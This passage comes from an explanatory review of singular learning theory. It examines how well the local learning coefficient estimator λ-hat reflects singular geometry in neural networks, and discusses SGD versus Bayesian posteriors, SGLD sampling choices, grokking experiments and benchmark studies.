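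Vaintrob argues that λ-hat correctly describes the volume of low-loss settings at the scale where one measures it, but that reading it as a property of a singularity is a mistake.

### Many inputs and outputs

In a paper dated July 2026, Watanabe studies the same task for networks with M inputs and N outputs, and argues that singularities still matter in very wide networks. The widespread view that they stop mattering comes from a limit in which the weights stay near their starting values and the network behaves like a linear model. Watanabe compares two Bayesian learners. One keeps random first-layer weights fixed and learns only the output weights, which makes the model regular. The other learns both layers. The truth is zero plus noise, and every weight has a standard normal prior.

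With fixed first-layer weights, the generalisation error is HN/(2n) to leading order, where H is the number of hidden neurons, N the number of outputs and n the number of training examples. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, this is 500,000/n. Training both layers doubles the number of parameters to two million. A regular model of that size would have an error of 1,000,000/n, but Watanabe gives an upper bound of about 13,737/n for this network.

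The last figure appears to be too low. It comes from an approximation for very large H, and 10,000 neurons are too few for it when there are 100 inputs. The paper also states the general bound behind the approximation, which can be evaluated directly. The bound is lowest when the first-layer weights shrink like n^(−1/6), which makes the cubic and higher terms negligible. The million first-layer weights then contribute 1,000,000/6 and the remaining linear terms about 3,333, so the bound is about 170,000/n. Learning both layers is still better than fixing the first, but the proven advantage at these sizes is about threefold instead of 36-fold.

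The theorem assumes that n is far larger than H. It also omits a remainder that vanishes faster than 1/n, and gives no estimate of its size at a given n. It therefore shows that singularities still matter in wide networks given enough data, but it does not answer the objection about limited data. The exponent 1/6 is mildly encouraging, though, because the first-layer weights would shrink tenfold by a million observations, compared with 10⁴⁶ observations for Vaintrob's network. Networks with many inputs relative to their width may therefore approach the limit with much less data.

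### Evidence from a small network

Murfet considers it an empirical question whether asymptotic formulas are valid at realistic n. He pointed to experiments on a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau, Murfet and other colleagues published these experiments in 2023 as *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

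The network compresses a sparse input into two numbers and reconstructs it through a ReLU. Each input feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues showed that arranging these arrows as a regular polygon gives a critical point of the loss, a place where its slope is zero. Polygons with more corners can represent more features and have lower loss, but they have a higher local learning coefficient. The free energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior will move from polygons with fewer corners to polygons with more as n grows. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at increasing n, it moved in that order.

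This is direct evidence that the trade-off between loss and λ can describe a posterior at data sizes one can sample, even in a network whose activation function has a kink. But with six input features, the network has only 18 parameters, and Vaintrob already accepts that singular geometry can explain λ-hat in models with around 20.

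## Do networks trained by gradient descent behave as the theory predicts?

Chen and colleagues sampled from a posterior, which is what the theorems describe. Training with SGD instead follows one path from a random starting point and stops when the training budget runs out, perhaps far from any equilibrium. The amount of data also stays fixed during training, so training steps do not correspond to the growing n in the free energy formula.

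The redundant neuron shows how different the two outcomes can be. If a and b move downhill on its loss, a²b², in very small steps without noise, a² − b² never changes. A run that starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 ends at a = 0.69 and b = 0. A run reaches the crossing only if a and b start equal in size. Weight decay, which is often added to training and shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would then pull a towards zero too. So a network can reach a singular point for a reason unrelated to the volume around it.

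### Is SGD nearly Bayesian?

Skalse regards the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling as minor. The evidence is a 2020 paper by Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Ard Louis, which found that SGD arrives at particular functions about as often as Bayesian sampling does. Murfet and Vaintrob think the gap is larger. Skalse's question about generalisation depends on these frequencies, but they are weak evidence of where the weights end up. On the redundant neuron's cross, for example, SGD and the posterior could favour the same function but different points, with different local geometry.

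In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to derive the connection between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss parameter settings. In their model, λ describes how the volume of the pores scales, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how much of that volume SGD can reach. If SGD settles into a steady state, its density within a region of roughly constant λ is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), up to a constant in the exponent, which is a posterior at a different temperature. The diffusion coefficient D is ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is a length scale that the researcher chooses.

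To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of approximate posterior samples. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After the temperature correction, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose ξ by checking how well the predicted SGD distribution matched the observed one, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

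They also checked on larger models that d_s is at most λ, as the theory requires. For a language model with a million parameters, for example, d_s was 21.4 and λ-hat was 32. This check is weaker than it looks because they compute d_s by multiplying 2λ-hat by the exponent at which the weights drift away over time. λ-hat cancels out, so the inequality holds whenever that exponent is at most 1/2, the value for ordinary random motion. The theory also assumes large batches and a small learning rate, and it does not explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are standard for training language models.

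Wang and Murfet took a more direct approach by changing the posterior and checking whether the networks SGD produced changed accordingly. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: accept only properly nested strings, or accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different answers on strings that the researchers left out of training, and a network that has learned the nesting rule classifies these correctly. The 100 networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.31 on these strings.

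Wang and Murfet then added training examples chosen to raise λ-hat for the nesting solution while barely affecting the counting solution. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned the counting rule, with an average accuracy of 0.004. A second set of examples, meant to raise λ-hat for the counting solution, instead lowered it for both solutions, but more for nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.50. Both times SGD shifted towards the solution whose λ-hat had become relatively lower, as the posterior would. This is good evidence that λ-hat can predict the outcome of training, but it doesn't establish that λ is the cause, because the added examples also change the gradients from the first step onwards.

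Predicting when SGD will move from one solution to another has proved harder. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) applied a law from chemistry in which waiting times depend exponentially on energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 showed grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after the network has memorised its training data. The change in free energy was related to the waiting time in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In chemistry, the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada did not measure.

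### Sampling around a trained network

The average loss in the formula for λ-hat usually comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with deliberate noise. Each step changes the weights w by

(ε/2) × [−nβ × (gradient of the loss on a random batch) + γ(ŵ − w)] + noise.

The noise in each weight is normal with variance ε. The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, and the term with γ pulls them back towards the trained weights ŵ. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The researcher discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest.

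Researchers have to choose the step size ε, the leash strength γ, the factor nβ, the batch size and the number of steps. The sampler can diverge if ε is too large, and if ε is too small, it may still be close to ŵ when the run ends, which makes λ-hat too low. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the leash should be loose enough for the samples to capture the volume of the minimum but tight enough to keep them out of neighbouring minima. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume, partly because SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle.

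Even perfect sampling leaves λ-hat dependent on γ. Take a model with a million weights whose loss is an ordinary bowl, K = ½ Σ hᵢwᵢ², where every curvature hᵢ is positive. The bowl has no singularity, so λ is 500,000. Each direction contributes

½ × nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

to λ-hat. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and hardly at all if its curvature is well below that. Suppose the i-th curvature is 1/i². With a million observations and γ = 1, λ-hat is about 211. With γ = 100, it is about 21.

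The baseline loss Lₙ(ŵ) must also be estimated accurately, because the formula multiplies any error in it by nβ. With a million observations, an error of 0.001 changes λ-hat by 72.

### Networks with a known λ

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues tested λ-hat on such networks with up to 100 million parameters and reported that it was accurate. However, they generated the weights at random and compared the estimates with the smallest λ among all optimal weight settings. That value is only a lower bound on λ at the weights they had generated.

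In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed optimal parameter settings whose own λ they could calculate, so that they could check the samplers' estimates. They used the most singular optima in networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and more typical optima in networks with up to about 10,000. All five samplers had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's estimates diverged at those step sizes. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical optima but consistently too low at the most singular ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly, but their estimates at typical optima were too high.

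How a sampler fails also matters, because the true λ of a real network is unknown. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated λ-hat for parts of a four-layer transformer, RMSPropSGLD, one of the adaptive samplers, failed conspicuously if the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of error.

No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the optimum. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly without sampling, but only for models with two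 parameters.

Deep linear networks are also an easier case than the networks people use. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that λ in these networks is always half the local codimension (roughly the number of independent constraints that define the optimal set). The benchmark therefore includes flatness like that of a²b² but not like that of w⁴, where λ is less than half the codimension. Their construction also makes some singular values of the target matrix exactly zero and keeps the others between about 0.37 and 2.7. Vaintrob objected that trained weight matrices have no such gap. The benchmark shows that samplers can recover λ approximately when the singularity is exact and clearly visible at the scale they explore.

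### What λ-hat tracks during training

When a network's λ is unknown, researchers check whether λ-hat changes with something they can observe. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, under different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ-hat and higher test accuracy. Most of the training losses fell almost to zero, so they did not show this difference.

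In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues measured λ-hat throughout the training of small transformers and used changes in it to divide training into stages. One transformer was a two-layer language model with three million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps, and others learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, many of these stages coincide with interpretable changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour. So λ-hat can help to locate such changes, though not every stage had an interpretation.

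In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues found a close, sometimes linear, correlation between λ-hat and how far one can compress Pythia language models with methods such as rounding their weights. This makes sense because rounding moves each weight by a small but finite amount, and the resulting rise in loss depends on the shape of the loss at that scale, whether or not there is a singularity.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in two-layer networks with activation function x², on addition modulo a prime p. For K hidden neurons, and under assumptions that rule out special solutions, they derived λ = K(3p − 1)/2. The final λ-hat grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. This is weak evidence for the singular theory, because the network has 3pK weights, and half that number also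 grows linearly with p and K. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, compared with 81,408 for half the number of weights.

In their main experiment, with 100 random starts at these sizes, λ-hat, computed from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new data jumped. The researchers interpreted the decline as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with low λ. Their formulas do not establish that the memorising solution has the higher λ. The formula for memorisation gives at most pK/2, about 27,000 here, which is well below the 80,896 for the generalising solution. The two numbers are hardly comparable, since the first is for a network with a frozen first layer and the second also includes the first-layer weights.

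λ-hat is also difficult to measure partway through training, because the weights are not yet at a minimum and the sampler can move to lower losses until its average loss is below the baseline. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* documents this for five small ReLU networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the usual estimate averaged −3,161, although λ can never be negative. The average became positive only around the ninth pass, and it rose from 253 to 373 between the 40th and the 100th. Using the lowest loss that the sampler had visited as the baseline reversed this trend, with the same samples giving a decline from 117 to 91.

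The paper's alternative uses the variance of the loss, which needs no baseline. But evaluating the loss on random batches adds noise, which made up 77.5% of the total variance at the 40th pass. Between the 40th and 100th passes, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, but it rose from 180 to 228 after the noise was subtracted. The 77.5% figure applies to this estimator, not to the usual λ-hat. The result also depends on how far sampling can move from the trained weights, and the paper presents it as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not as a measurement of λ.

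### Volume without a singularity

λ-hat can be accurate on linear networks and follow what other networks learn without a singularity being responsible in the second case. The bowl with a million weights illustrates this. If training divided all its curvatures by four, λ-hat would fall from 211 to about 105, while the true λ would stay at 500,000. Reading this fall as a move to a more singular point would be the mistake that Vaintrob warns against.

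Something similar seems to have happened in another of Lakkapragada's experiments, which fitted polynomials to 500 data points. λ-hat was lower than half the degree of the polynomial, the value Lakkapragada expected from theory, and it was lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Small curvatures can explain this. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x⁵⁰ is never larger than 10⁻¹⁵, so its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss and adds almost nothing to λ-hat. This is a better explanation than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval, which cannot be right because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points.

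Cullen and colleagues compared λ-hat with the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature that adds up the curvatures in all directions. The two rose and fell together until the end of grokking, after which λ-hat kept falling while the trace rose. The researchers conclude that curvature alone does not capture singular complexity. But one measure can also rise while the other falls at an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, which has no singularity. The steepest directions dominate the trace, whereas λ-hat roughly counts the directions whose curvature is above a threshold. If a few steep directions become steeper while many moderate ones flatten, the trace rises and λ-hat falls.

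In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), Zhongtian Chen and Murfet give a theoretical account of what λ-hat measures in language models. They break the distribution of text into modes, or patterns of different strengths, and show that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. λ-hat therefore describes an effective distribution that leaves out the weaker modes, rather than the true distribution of text. A higher β makes the estimate sensitive to finer detail. This would explain why λ-hat can be stable even when the trained weights are not an exact minimum of the population loss. On this account, much of Vaintrob's point about scale is right, but the effective loss could still have a singularity that shapes the volume.

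One way to look for such a singularity is to vary n or β over a wide range. If a singularity controls the volume, λ-hat should level off near that singularity's λ, though more slowly if the multiplicity is above one. In the bowl, λ-hat does not level off at realistic sizes, rising from 211 at a million observations to about 1,830 at 100 million. In Vaintrob's tanh experiment, λ-hat also kept growing over the range he sampled. A plateau in a trained transformer would be much better evidence for a singularity than a λ-hat that only changes along with learning, even though nobody can yet calculate the transformer's true λ for comparison.
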